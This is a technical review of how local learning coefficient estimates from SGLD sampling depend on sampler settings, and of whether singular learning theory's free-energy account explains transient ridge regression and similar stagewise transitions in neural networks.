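Their theory matters for the search for governing parameters because, if ridge-like behaviour is an unfinished form of dMMSE, there may be no ridge minimum for the network to reach or leave. The network's complexity could instead rise gradually as it learns the remaining terms. A gradual rise would easily fit the curves at larger $M$, which stay above the baseline without a distinct spike. The spikes at smaller $M$ fit less well, unless those networks learn the remaining terms in a short burst.

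## How much do the estimates depend on the sampler's settings?

Hoogland et al. and Carroll et al. estimate the LLC with the same formula and the same sampler, SGLD, but with very different settings, so their estimates can't be compared with each other. The argument about transient ridge needs only comparisons within one study, so the question is whether those would hold under different settings.

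### Two sets of settings

| Setting | Hoogland and colleagues | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the loss, $n\beta$ | 66.7 | 30 |
| Localisation strength, $\gamma$ | 13.3 | 0.01 |
| Step size, $\eta$ | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
| Chains | 10 | 8 |
| Steps per chain | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Of these, burn-in | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Sequences per batch | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Parameters in the network | 51,717 | 2.65 million |

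In theory, $n\beta$ should be $n/\log n$. Hoogland and colleagues sample from a fixed set of about a million sequences, so this rule would give about 75,600, more than a thousand times the value they use. The rule would give 66.7 for a dataset of about 400 sequences and 30 for one of about 150.

Hoogland and colleagues' shortcut of using the batch size for $n$ doesn't give 66.7 either, since a batch of 1,024 would give 148. That value probably comes from their search for good settings, which used the combined quantity $\eta n\beta/2$. Setting this quantity to a round 0.01 gives 66.7 at their step size.

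The actual weight on the data is even smaller, because both studies use squared error. With noise of variance 0.125, one unit of squared error corresponds to four units of log-likelihood. An $n\beta$ of 66.7 therefore gives the data the weight of about 17 predictions, or two of the 8-pair sequences. An $n\beta$ of 30 gives the data the weight of 7.5 predictions, or about half of a 16-pair sequence. The sampler can therefore visit networks that would have almost no probability under a Bayesian posterior based on a million sequences.

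### What holds the sampler near the checkpoint?

The biggest apparent difference between the studies, a factor of about 1,300 in localisation strength, probably matters much less than its size suggests, because Carroll and colleagues' chains end before the localisation pull has had time to affect them.

At each step, the pull closes a fraction $\eta\gamma/2$ of the distance back to the checkpoint. This fraction is 0.2% with Hoogland and colleagues' settings, so the pull alone would halve a displacement in about 350 steps. With Carroll and colleagues' settings, the pull closes only 0.1% of the distance over the whole chain. At their step size, almost any $\gamma$ below 1 would have given the same estimates.

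Their chains stay near the checkpoint because they are short. In a direction where the loss is flat, the noise moves each parameter in a random walk, with a standard deviation of 0.35 by the end of burn-in and 0.45 by the end of the chain. In an endless chain, the standard deviation would reach 10. In Hoogland and colleagues' chains, the pull toward the checkpoint limits it to 0.27, so the two samplers move about equally far in flat directions.

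The table below shows how this affects the estimate. Each row describes a single direction along which the loss rises quadratically, so the correct contribution to the LLC is always 0.50. The values are calculated for an isolated direction, without the extra noise from small batches.

| Loss along the direction | Settings of Hoogland and colleagues | Settings of Carroll and colleagues | $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 0.01$, endless chain |
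|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $0.1w^2$ | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| $0.01w^2$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| $0.001w^2$ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.43 |

With both sets of settings, the estimate includes steep directions almost fully and shallow ones hardly at all, and the cutoff is at nearly the same curvature. But Carroll and colleagues' cutoff depends on the length of the chain. With a chain ten times as long, the estimate would include directions with a tenth of the curvature, and it would rise if the network has many of them.

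Both papers print the sampler's update with a localisation term half as strong as their target distribution implies, which matters for anyone repeating the work. If the code does the same, the effective localisation strengths are half those listed. That would raise the 0.25 in the table to 0.33 and leave the comparison much the same.

### Choosing the step size

No theory gives the right step size for a transformer, so researchers look for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate hardly changes. Carroll and colleagues took checkpoints from different stages of a few training runs and estimated the LLC at many combinations of step size and $n\beta$. They looked for a plateau between steps too small for the chain to spread out and steps so large that it overshoots. They then chose the largest $n\beta$ that still had a plateau, and the largest step size on it, to keep the chains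 short.

The plateau is also evidence about chain length, because doubling a small step size lets the chain spread about as far as doubling the number of steps. A wide plateau is therefore evidence that few directions lie close to the cutoff in the table above. The check is weaker because the trial chains had 1,500 steps and the final ones had 4,000. The search also covered only the step size and $n\beta$, though varying $\gamma$ would have revealed little without trying much larger values.

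Hoogland and colleagues searched over all three settings and give rules of thumb. The step size should be large enough for the estimate to settle within each chain. The pull should be just strong enough to keep chains from escaping to better solutions. $\beta$ should be as large as possible, up to the theoretical $1/\log n$. They also recommend plotting the running estimate against the number of steps, which makes three kinds of failure easy to see.

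The first is divergence, where the chain overshoots further with each step. Degenerate directions make this harder to avoid, because a step size that is safe near the minimum can be unsafe further out. For a loss of $w^4$ and Hoogland and colleagues' settings, each step multiplies $w$ by about $1 - 0.04w^2$, ignoring the pull and the noise. From $w = 1$, the chain moves back towards zero. From $w = 8$, it jumps to −12.5, then to 65, then to about −11,000. A chain can therefore run normally for thousands of steps and then diverge after the noise carries it too far from the minimum.

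If the steps are too small, the running estimate is still climbing when the chain ends. This is less obvious than divergence because the result looks like a reasonable number.

The third is an escape to lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. A stronger pull limits such escapes, but a simple calculation suggests that Carroll and colleagues' estimates suffer less from them despite the weaker pull. Suppose the loss falls along one direction with a constant slope of 0.1. In Hoogland and colleagues' chains, the drift stops when the pull balances the slope, and the estimate ends up 3.3 too low. In Carroll and colleagues' chains, the drift never stops, but it covers less distance in 4,000 steps and the resulting drop in loss is multiplied by a smaller $n\beta$, so the estimate is only 0.7 too low. With much longer chains, Carroll and colleagues' error would become the larger one.

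Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work well at the end of training may make the sampler diverge earlier in training, when they think the loss landscape is more complex. A researcher who wants to track the estimates over training must therefore either find one compromise for all checkpoints or change the settings along the way, in which case the estimates can no longer be compared.

### Had the chains settled?

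Carroll and colleagues chose a compromise and checked it at 25 checkpoints. For each, they compared the average over the first 10% of the retained steps with the average over the last 50%. The difference was below 1% of the overall average at 16 checkpoints and below 2% at 22.

The chains did much worse on a standard test, the Geweke diagnostic. It divides the difference between the same two averages by the standard error of that difference, and a settled chain should usually score between −2 and 2. Most of the chains scored far outside this range. Carroll and colleagues disregarded these scores on the grounds that the test picks up trends too small to matter.

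Their reasoning is correct but incomplete. Suppose the average loss is 5.00 in the early part and 5.02 in the late part, and single draws vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 150 early draws and 750 late ones, treated as independent, the Geweke score is about 4.5, a clear failure. But the drift is only 0.4% of the loss, and at $n\beta = 30$ it changes the estimate by 0.6.

However, the Geweke scores show that most chains were still moving when they stopped. The percentage test measures how far a chain drifted over about 1,000 steps. If a drift of 1% continued at the same rate, a chain ten times as long would end about a third higher. The drift may not continue, but a chain whose estimate is limited mainly by its length could easily behave this way. The percentage test therefore supports the estimates as measurements at one chain length, but it is weaker evidence that they have reached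 a limit.

The clearest failures were at the final checkpoints of runs with low $M$, which supply the dMMSE values in the range where dMMSE must be simpler than ridge for the account to hold. If these chains were still climbing, the estimates are too low, and the true dMMSE values would cross the ridge value at a smaller $M$. Carroll and colleagues accepted some unsettled chains so that they could use the same settings everywhere. That is reasonable for a first study, but rerunning only the 24 final checkpoints with longer chains would take little compute.

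### Noise between repeated estimates

Estimates from a settled chain still vary slightly from run to run. In Hoogland and colleagues' study, the seed-to-seed deviation of 4.2 is larger than the rise of 3.56 in LR5.

Their published curve looks smoother than this noise would suggest because they restarted the random number generator with the same seed at every checkpoint. Each estimate then uses the same sequence of batches and the same injected noise, so neighbouring checkpoints tend to err in the same direction. This is a sensible way to measure changes, since subtracting one estimate from another cancels the errors they share, but a smooth curve is then not evidence of accurate values. The effect of the seeding is barely visible for most of training and becomes noticeable towards the end, where LR5 is.

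Several other choices made little difference. Once the dataset that the sampler draws from was large enough, enlarging it further did not change the estimates. Batches of 1,024 and 8,192 sequences gave similar results. Computing the loss on the batch that the sampler had just used for its gradient, instead of on a fresh one, also had little effect.

### How much worse are the sampled networks?

Dividing an estimate by $n\beta$ gives the average amount by which the sampled networks' loss exceeds the checkpoint's. In Hoogland and colleagues' run, the estimate rose by about 170 over LR1 and LR2. If it started near zero, the average excess at the peak was $170/66.7$, or about 2.5. The network's loss had fallen by 2.53 over the same period, so the sampled networks' average loss was about as high as the network's loss before those 40,000 steps of training. With the theoretical $n\beta$, an LLC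 of 170 would correspond to an average excess of only 0.002.

Neither paper makes this comparison, but the published changes for each stage let us extend it. The average loss of the sampled networks is the checkpoint's loss plus the estimate divided by 66.7, so we can calculate how that average changed.

| Stage | Change in the checkpoint's loss | Change in the estimate, divided by 66.7 | Change in the sampled networks' loss |
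|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | −0.32 | +0.32 | 0.00 |
| LR2 | −2.21 | +2.23 | +0.02 |
| LR3 | −0.07 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| LR4 | −0.05 | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| LR5 | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

The seed-to-seed noise is about 0.06 in these units, or 0.09 for a difference between two independent estimates. So the sampled networks' loss was the same, within the noise, at the start of training, after 1,000 steps and after 40,000 steps. Over this period, the LLC estimate rose by almost exactly 66.7 times as much as the checkpoint's loss fell.

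The simplest explanation is that the sampler damages the network so badly that it ends at about the same loss wherever it starts. If so, the rise of 170 gives very little information beyond the loss curve, and it isn't separate evidence that the network became more complex. The match covers only the ends of the stages, and the curves could differ in between, but two agreements this close are hard to attribute to chance.

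They are not mathematically necessary either. Hoogland and colleagues also tracked a small language model, using a stronger pull ($\gamma = 100$) and chains of only 200 steps. In the model's first stage, its loss fell by 2.33 and the estimate rose by 26.4. With $n\beta = 21.7$ for that model, this means the sampled networks' loss fell by about 1.1, so they kept roughly half of the model's improvement.

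The falls in LR3 and LR4 are different. The checkpoint's loss was still decreasing, which alone would have raised the estimate, but the sampled networks' loss dropped by almost 1. The trained network had therefore become much more robust to random changes in its parameters. This fits with the collapse of weights to zero, since noise in unused weights does no harm. We therefore learn most about the landscape from the decline, although the free-energy account explains that part of the curve least well.

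At these settings, the sampled networks behave less like the checkpoint than the word "local" in the coefficient's name suggests. They are near it only in the sense that no single parameter has moved very far, and even that overstates how close they are. In Carroll and colleagues' networks, the random walk in a flat direction is more than ten times as large as the standard deviation of PyTorch's default starting weights, which is about 0.03 for a layer with 512 inputs. An estimate made this way measures how much performance a network loses under a heavy, partly random disturbance. That may well track the LLC, but it is far from the limit that defines it.

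For transient ridge, a fall in loss can look like a rise in complexity. At $n\beta = 30$, the estimate rises by 15 if the network's loss falls by 0.5 and the sampled networks' loss stays the same. Training loss does fall as a network moves from ridge to dMMSE, so this effect could produce part of the spike near the critical time. It could also raise the final dMMSE estimates above the ridge value at intermediate $M$, because dMMSE has the lower loss there.

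A lower checkpoint loss can't explain the results at low $M$. There, dMMSE has both a lower loss and a lower estimate than ridge, so the networks sampled around dMMSE must have a lower average loss than those sampled around ridge, by more than the gap between the two solutions' own losses. This is evidence that the dMMSE solution is more robust for short task lists. The claim that dMMSE is the more complex solution at intermediate $M$ still needs checking. Plotting the sampled loss and the checkpoint's loss as separate curves would show how much of each rise in the estimate comes from the landscape, and it needs no new sampling if the chains' losses were saved.

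Comparing the sampled networks with one that always predicts zero also gives a rough check on the level of the estimates. With $D = 8$, always predicting zero gives a loss of 8.125, and ridge on new Gaussian tasks can't get below about 2.4 when averaged over 16 positions. If a network at ridge has an estimate above about 170, its sampled networks do worse on average than always predicting zero.

### Testing samplers against known answers

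When the true LLC is known, one can measure a sampler's errors directly. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, measured these errors for five samplers on deep linear networks, extending earlier tests of plain SGLD. They used four size classes, from about 100,000 to about 100 million parameters, with 100 randomly generated problems in each. Each estimate came from the last 10% of a single 50,000-step chain.

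Plain SGLD, the sampler in both regression studies, gave estimates that were right on average at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its chains diverged there. Two adaptive versions, based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, give each parameter its own step size, which is smaller when that parameter's recent gradients have been large. Both were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and their errors varied less from one network to the next.

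Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump far above half the number of parameters, the upper limit for a true LLC. The Adam version gets worse gradually, and its loss traces can look normal even when its estimates are wrong. Noticeable failures are much safer in a transformer, where the true LLC is unknown. On one attention head of a four-layer language model, the RMSProp version was again stable over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD.

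The adaptive samplers' advantage over plain SGLD was less clear in the smallest class. Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer is smaller still, so there is no strong reason to think plain SGLD gave poor estimates for it. Carroll and colleagues' main networks fall between the classes of 1 million and 10 million parameters, where the adaptive samplers were clearly better, so their estimates would be more useful to repeat.

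Hitchcock and Hoogland also explain why existing theory doesn't settle the question. Most proofs that SGLD samples correctly assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with $L$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2L$, so this assumption fails for two or more layers. Earlier work had shown that the basic algorithm behind SGLD can diverge in such cases, as in the $w^4$ example above. The good results on the benchmark therefore have no theoretical explanation. Hitchcock and Hoogland think the central open question is what determines the region a chain explores in practice. In the regression studies, chain length appears to be a major factor.

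The conditions in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark were much closer to the theory than those in either regression study. They used an $n\beta$ of about 72,000 and started every chain at an exact minimum. Their results show that SGLD-type samplers can measure a degenerate landscape at a fine scale, but do not show how well these samplers work at an $n\beta$ of 30 or 67, starting from a checkpoint in the middle of training.

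### Wrong values in the right order

The account of transient ridge only requires the LLC estimates to rank two solutions correctly, so an error that scaled every estimate by the same factor would not affect it.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often a sampler puts a pair of networks in the correct order. The adaptive samplers again did better in the larger classes. They also got the order right at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This makes sense because stopping a chain too early lowers every estimate, often by a similar proportion. The result is encouraging for the regression studies, where unsettled chains are a known problem.

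But the pairs in this test were probably easier than the ones that matter here. Networks in the largest class had 2 to 40 layers of 500 to 3,000 units each, so many pairs must have had very different true LLCs. Ridge and dMMSE are two solutions in the same architecture, and near the crossing their estimates are close by definition.

Systematic error can also put the estimates in the wrong order. Suppose one solution has 200 steep directions, each with a loss of $w^2$, and another has 300 shallow ones, each with a loss of $0.1w^2$. Their true LLCs are 100 and 150. From the contributions calculated earlier, Hoogland and colleagues' settings would give about 92 and 75, and Carroll and colleagues' about 100 and 93. In both cases, the simpler solution gets the higher estimate. Using the same settings for both solutions doesn't prevent this, because the error depends on the curvature of each landscape.

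Nobody knows whether ridge and dMMSE differ in this way. A network that stores individual tasks could easily have a different mix of steep and shallow directions from one that computes a general formula. The most direct check would be to repeat the end-of-training comparison at several values of $n\beta$ and several chain lengths. If the dMMSE estimate crosses the ridge estimate at about the same $M$ every time, their order is probably right even if all the values are wrong. If the crossing moves a lot, its agreement with the onset of transience could be due to the settings.

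## Do other tasks show the same order of simple and complex solutions?

If training generally trades loss against complexity, transient ridge should not be unique. The LLC should also rise in other networks when they replace the solution they first settled on with one that fits better. Researchers have estimated the LLC during training in several such networks. A rising estimate alone is weak support for this tradeoff, because almost any network first computes something trivial and later something less trivial.

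### Polygons in a small autoencoder

Chen and colleagues studied an autoencoder small enough to calculate some of its LLCs exactly. It has six inputs, only one active at a time, and two hidden units, so it has to represent six features in a plane, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature has two weights, which define an arrow in the plane, and a bias, making 18 parameters in total.

The solutions include regular polygons. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth feature. In the 6-gon, the network represents all six features.

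| Solution | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| 5-gon with a positive sixth bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

One can get these LLCs by counting the directions that affect the loss, each of which contributes 1/2. In the plain 5-gon, the ignored feature's arrow and bias can change a little without affecting the loss, and the whole figure can rotate. That leaves 14 directions, so the LLC is 7. In the 6-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias have definite best values, so only the rotation is free. That leaves 17 directions, so the LLC is 17/2.

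To test the free-energy formula, Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at many sample sizes. The formula predicts a switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at 601 samples, and they observed it between 600 and 700. The prediction includes an estimate of the prior's effect. The differences in loss and LLC alone would put the switch at about 445, so the lower-order terms matter even in this tiny network. The agreement between prediction and observation is good evidence for the formula because the LLCs came from a calculation rather than from SGLD.

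They then trained the same network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. They started 30 runs near a high-loss 4-gon to make transitions easier to see, and fewer than ten had a transition. In each of those runs, the loss dropped suddenly and the estimated LLC jumped. The transitions include one into the 5-gon and one from it to the version with a positive sixth bias, so the 5-gon is a transient solution. The LLC rises by 1.5 when the network leaves it.

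But the posterior's switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon never appeared in training. Gradient descent instead moved from the plain 5-gon to a version with a positive bias. This lowered the loss and raised the complexity, as the account predicts, but it happened before the posterior would have switched. With 1,000 examples, the formula makes the plain 5-gon about 30 times as probable as the version with a positive bias, which becomes more probable only at about 1,600. These runs also reused the same 1,000 examples thousands of times, so training steps cannot stand in for new samples, though they might in the regression experiments.

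The exact values also let us check the estimator. When the step size was tuned separately for groups of similar solutions, the estimator gave 7.7, 9.9 and 9.0 for the three solutions in the table. The errors were 0.5 to 1.4, not much smaller than the relevant gap of 1.5. When one set of settings was used for whole training runs, some estimates for the most degenerate solutions were negative, but Chen and colleagues report that the order of the estimates was still right.

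### An agent that heads for the corner

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible expected return and the agent's own, and prove a version of the free-energy formula for it. As with ridge, the proof needs an extra condition for any solution that is only a local optimum, and this condition has to be checked case by case.

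In one experiment, a mouse moves around an 11 × 11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The reward shrinks the longer the mouse takes. In 40% of episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The network controlling the mouse typically learns three policies in turn.

| Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
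| Take a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The first two policies each last for a long stretch of training and are then quickly replaced, so both are transient. At each switch, the regret falls sharply and the LLC estimate rises sharply. The estimates come from 25 independently trained networks, so this stepwise pattern is much better replicated than the LLC curves for transient ridge.

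Falling regret could raise the estimate without any change in the landscape, just as falling loss could in the regression transformers. Elliott and colleagues used an $n\beta$ of 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means that the sampled policies had 0.33 more regret than the trained one, which is a lot when no return can exceed 1. If the sampler always raised the policy's regret to the same level, the estimates would lie on a straight line when plotted against regret. Elliott and colleagues tested for such a line in the 23 runs that showed all three policies and rejected it, with a p-value of about 0.0001. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, but falling regret may still account for part of the rise.

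They avoided the problem in another experiment by re-estimating the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The second and third policies are both perfect in these episodes, so regret there does not change when the network moves from one to the other. The estimate still often spiked or changed direction at the switch. This is the study's most interesting result for transient ridge, because it suggests that the estimator can detect a change of solution that the loss does not show. However, these estimates varied much more within and between runs, and a spike is weaker evidence than a lasting rise.

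Elliott and colleagues also varied the task, which allows a comparison somewhat like the one across $M$. When later rewards are worth almost as much as early ones, wasted steps reduce the total reward less, so the first policy is at less of a disadvantage. The formula then predicts a later switch to the second policy, and the switch did come later.

Putting the cheese in random places more often should have the opposite effect, because by Elliott and colleagues' reasoning it makes leaving the first policy more worthwhile. But in their fit to the switching times, the switch comes about 70 steps later for every extra 10 percentage points of random placement. This could still be consistent with the formula if the LLC gap between the policies also widened, but without a measurement of that gap, the result is weak evidence against the formula.

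After the last switch, the estimate slowly declined in every run, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think the network was learning simpler ways to represent the same policy. The late fall in the regression transformers looks similar, so such a decline may be common once a network has reached its final solution.

### Bigrams, n-grams and induction

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the LLC of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters as it learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. They divided its training into five stages, using the same method as for their regression transformer.

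The last column below is a rough calculation from the published changes in loss, using this model's $n\beta$ of 21.7. It shows how much the estimate would rise if the model's own loss fell and the loss of the sampled networks stayed the same.

| Steps | What the model learned | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Rise from falling loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | bigrams: which token tends to follow which | −2.33 | +26.4 | 50.6 |
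| 900 to 6,500 | common sequences of three or more tokens (n-grams) | −1.22 | +22.5 | 26.5 |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | to attend to the previous token | −0.18 | −1.57 | 3.9 |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | induction: finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting what followed it | −0.40 | +8.62 | 8.7 |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | nothing that they could identify | −0.34 | +1.77 | 7.4 |

The bigram solution rises and fades much as ridge does. The model's predictions get closer to those of a pure bigram predictor until about step 900, when they are within 0.3 nats (the unit of loss here) of the best possible match. They then move away as the model starts to use more of the text. The LLC estimate rises by 22.5 over the next stage, as the account predicts.

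The claim that later solutions replace earlier ones is harder to support. The model probably still uses common n-grams after it learns induction, since both help with ordinary text. Hoogland and colleagues also found that the attention heads behind induction start to work together during the n-gram stage, before this shows in the model's outputs. The network seems more to be adding new methods to old ones than switching between separate solutions.

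The last column weakens the case further. During the induction stage, the estimate rises by almost exactly as much as falling loss alone would raise it, and in the n-gram stage falling loss could account for all of the rise. The model may well have become more complex in both stages, but these estimates add little evidence of that beyond the loss curve.

In the third stage, the loss and the LLC estimate both fall, so there is no tradeoff between them. The estimate drops by 1.57, about 3% of its rise up to that point. But the falling loss alone would have raised the estimate by 3.9, so the sampled networks must have improved more than the model did. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the estimate's fall may be related to interactions between attention heads, but leave the explanation open.

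### Grokking runs the other way

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples long before it does well on new ones. The usual task is addition modulo a prime $p$, where the network is trained on some of the possible sums and tested on the rest. The memorising solution is the transient one here, whereas in transient ridge it is the generalising solution that fades.

In grokking, the training loss is close to zero both before and after the network generalises, so the two solutions' loss terms in the free-energy formula nearly cancel, and the LLC should determine which solution is favoured. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* therefore treats grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising solution with a lower one.

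The paper's formula shows how a large difference could arise. It covers networks whose hidden units square their inputs. With $d$ inputs, $p$ outputs and $K$ hidden units, the LLC at a typical solution is

$$\lambda = \frac{K(d+p-1)}{2},$$

as long as $K$ is not too large. When some units are duplicates or switched off, $K$ counts only the distinct active ones, provided that the remaining solution is otherwise typical. For addition modulo 53, $d = 106$ and each distinct unit adds 79 to the LLC. A solution that managed with ten fewer distinct units would have an LLC lower by 790. Whether a particular generalising network really uses fewer units is a separate question.

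The most extensive measurements are in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025). Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on 40% of the sums modulo 53, and only 168 of them grokked. He estimated the LLC of each of these before and after it grokked, but presents the differences as a histogram and gives no typical value. He mainly wanted to test whether the change in free energy predicts how long a network takes to grok, and found a weak relationship in the expected direction.

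Lakkapragada repeated the timing test on 60 superposition autoencoders. The direction of the relationship depended on the method for detecting transitions, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

The estimates need some caution. Lakkapragada also applied the estimator to ordinary polynomials of increasing degree, whose LLC should be half the number of coefficients. The estimates were too low, and lower still when the inputs came from a narrower interval. This is probably because high powers of small inputs are close to zero, so the loss depends only weakly on their coefficients and the estimator's pull towards the checkpoint outweighs that dependence. Lakkapragada instead attributes the low estimates to different coefficients giving the same function on a limited interval, which is impossible because a polynomial's values on any interval determine all of its coefficients.

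The same problem could affect the grokking estimates. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes LLC estimation for the same task and data split, with $\gamma = 5$ and $n\beta = 2$. At those settings, a direction with a loss of $w^2$ contributes 0.22 to the estimate instead of 0.50, and one with a loss of $0.1w^2$ contributes only 0.04. Lakkapragada used the same $\gamma$, step size and number of steps, but does not report $n\beta$.

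The free-energy formula is consistent with a fall in the LLC at equal loss, but without lower-order terms it explains only where the network ends up, not why it memorises first. The *Basin-Selection* paper acknowledges this and notes that grokking happens on a fixed dataset, so $n$ stays constant and can't stand in for training time. The formula ranks the two solutions, while the optimiser determines when the network moves between them.

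This makes the theory more flexible than one might like, because it is consistent with a rise in the LLC if the loss falls and with a drop if the loss stays the same. The direction of the change is informative only if one also knows the losses.

Memorising is not always the more complex option, either. In a side experiment on a wave-like function, Lakkapragada found a lower LLC estimate for a wide network meant to memorise than for a simple model built from the right waves. The two models had different architectures, so the result does not directly apply to networks that switch between solutions, but it shows why one has to measure the LLC of dMMSE rather than assume that storing tasks makes it high.

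### The closest relatives have no estimates

The tasks most like transient ridge are ones where a network first learns a general method that uses its context and later relies on memory. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) described a clear example in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Their networks saw a series of labelled images and had to label one more. The correct label always appeared in the series, so a network could find it there. Each kind of image also kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels instead.

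Sequences with changed labels separate the two methods, because only the context helps on them. The networks' performance on these sequences rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. As with ridge, the networks lost a general ability they had already learned.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern. Each training sequence came from one of a fixed list of Markov chains, random processes in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next. A network can estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself, or work out which chain on the list produced the sequence and use what it has memorised about that chain. For some list lengths, the network uses the first method early in training and the second later. The length of the list corresponds to $M$ in regression.

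The transient ridge account predicts that, in both tasks, the memorising solution has the lower loss and the higher LLC, and that the LLC rises as the ability to learn from context fades. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published LLC estimates for either task.

### Which cases are real tests?

Besides a rising curve, a real test of the formula needs a prediction that could fail and the loss and LLC of both solutions, preferably obtained without relying on the run in question.

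| Task | Does a solution rise and fade? | LLC estimated during training? | LLC at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition autoencoder | yes | yes | rises |
| Reinforcement learning | yes | yes | rises |
| Language model | yes, for bigrams | yes | rises after the bigram stage |
| Grokking | yes, but memorisation comes first | yes | should fall |
| In-context classification | yes | no | unknown |
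| Markov chains | yes, for some list lengths | no | unknown |

By this standard, only the superposition autoencoder is a real test. The formula's prediction held for the posterior, but gradient descent raised the LLC without making the same switch. In the reinforcement-learning and language-model studies, complexity rises in steps. The reinforcement-learning result is much better evidence, because Elliott and colleagues derived the prediction first, used many seeds and checked that the estimate was not just a copy of the regret. Grokking concerns a different prediction, about solutions with equal loss.

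The most puzzling feature of transient ridge is that the network gets worse at something, and the two staircases also lack this feature. The mouse that goes straight to the cheese does at least as well as its predecessor wherever the cheese is, and there is no obvious reason for a language model that learns induction to get worse at predicting common phrases. Networks do lose an ability in the classification and Markov tasks, so LLC estimates there would be the most useful for judging whether the explanation extends beyond regression.

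## Does the theory get the timing right, and why does ridge regression sometimes stay?

According to the free-energy formula, a network with more training tasks should leave ridge regression later, and every network with a finite number of tasks should leave it eventually. Carroll and colleagues' networks do leave later as the number of tasks $M$ grows, but those with 362 or more tasks don't leave within 150,000 training steps.

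### When the networks turn

The table gives the main architecture's critical time, which is the step with the lowest loss on new Gaussian tasks. The third column is calculated from the batch size of 1,024.

| Task diversity $M$ | Critical time (steps) | Sequences per task by then | Where the network ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 164,000 | dMMSE |
| 24 | 3,030 | 129,000 | dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | 102,000 | dMMSE |
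| 46 | 3,300 | 73,000 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | 147,000 | dMMSE |
| 90 | 12,540 | 143,000 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | 118,000 | dMMSE |
| 182 | 24,900 | 140,000 | in between |
| 256 | 29,700 | 119,000 | in between |
| 362 | 28,300 | 80,000 | ridge |
| 512 | 34,400 | 69,000 | ridge |
| 724 | 39,900 | 56,000 | ridge |

The critical time rises almost sixfold from 16 to 128 tasks. It also rises with $M$ in the three smaller architectures, over the range where each shows transient ridge. Carroll and colleagues' account predicts both increases.

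It is weak evidence, though, because almost any account of memorisation would predict a delay when there is more to memorise. A rule that ignores complexity also fits fairly well. Every network up to $M = 256$ turns after training on each task between 73,000 and 164,000 times, a range of little more than a factor of two, while $M$ varies by a factor of 16.

The critical time also grows unevenly. It barely changes between 24 and 46 tasks, then nearly triples at 64. A smooth tradeoff does not explain this jump. It could be a quirk of the one training seed, or the loss curve might have two shallow dips, with the earlier one lower up to 46 tasks and the later one lower at 64.

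### Taking the formula literally

Suppose $n$ in the formula is the number of sequences the network has trained on, and take $M = 64$. At the first position, dMMSE's expected gain over ridge is $D/M = 8/64 = 0.125$. At later positions, dMMSE is never worse than ridge on the training distribution, so the average gap over 16 positions is at least $0.125/16 \approx 0.0078$.

If the LLC gap is 20, the preference changes when $n/\log n = 20/0.0078 \approx 2{,}560$, which gives about 26,000 sequences, or 25 training steps. An LLC gap of 200 gives about 320 steps. The network actually turned at step 9,200.

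| $M$ | Smallest possible loss gap | Switch if the LLC gap is 20 | Switch if the LLC gap is 200 | Observed critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0313 | step 5 | step 70 | 2,570 |
| 64 | 0.0078 | step 25 | step 320 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 0.0039 | step 55 | step 670 | 14,700 |

The mismatch is actually much larger, because these loss gaps include only the first position. Four examples are nearly always enough to tell 64 tasks apart, so from the fifth position onwards dMMSE has little error beyond the noise. But four examples leave four dimensions of an eight-dimensional task undetermined, so ridge's expected error is about 4 at the fifth position and about 3, 2 and 1 at the next three. These four positions alone bring the average gap to about $10/16 = 0.625$. Even with an LLC gap of 200, the switch would then come after about 2,500 sequences, in the third training step.

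Strictly, the formula requires a log-likelihood, which multiplies the gap by 64, to 40 per sequence. By step 9,200 the network has trained on 9.4 million sequences, so the loss term favours dMMSE by about 377 million. The LLC can't exceed half the number of parameters, and that half is about 1.3 million here, so the complexity term can't exceed about 21 million. The lower-order terms would have to make up the rest, which isn't credible because it comes to more than 130 for every parameter in the network.

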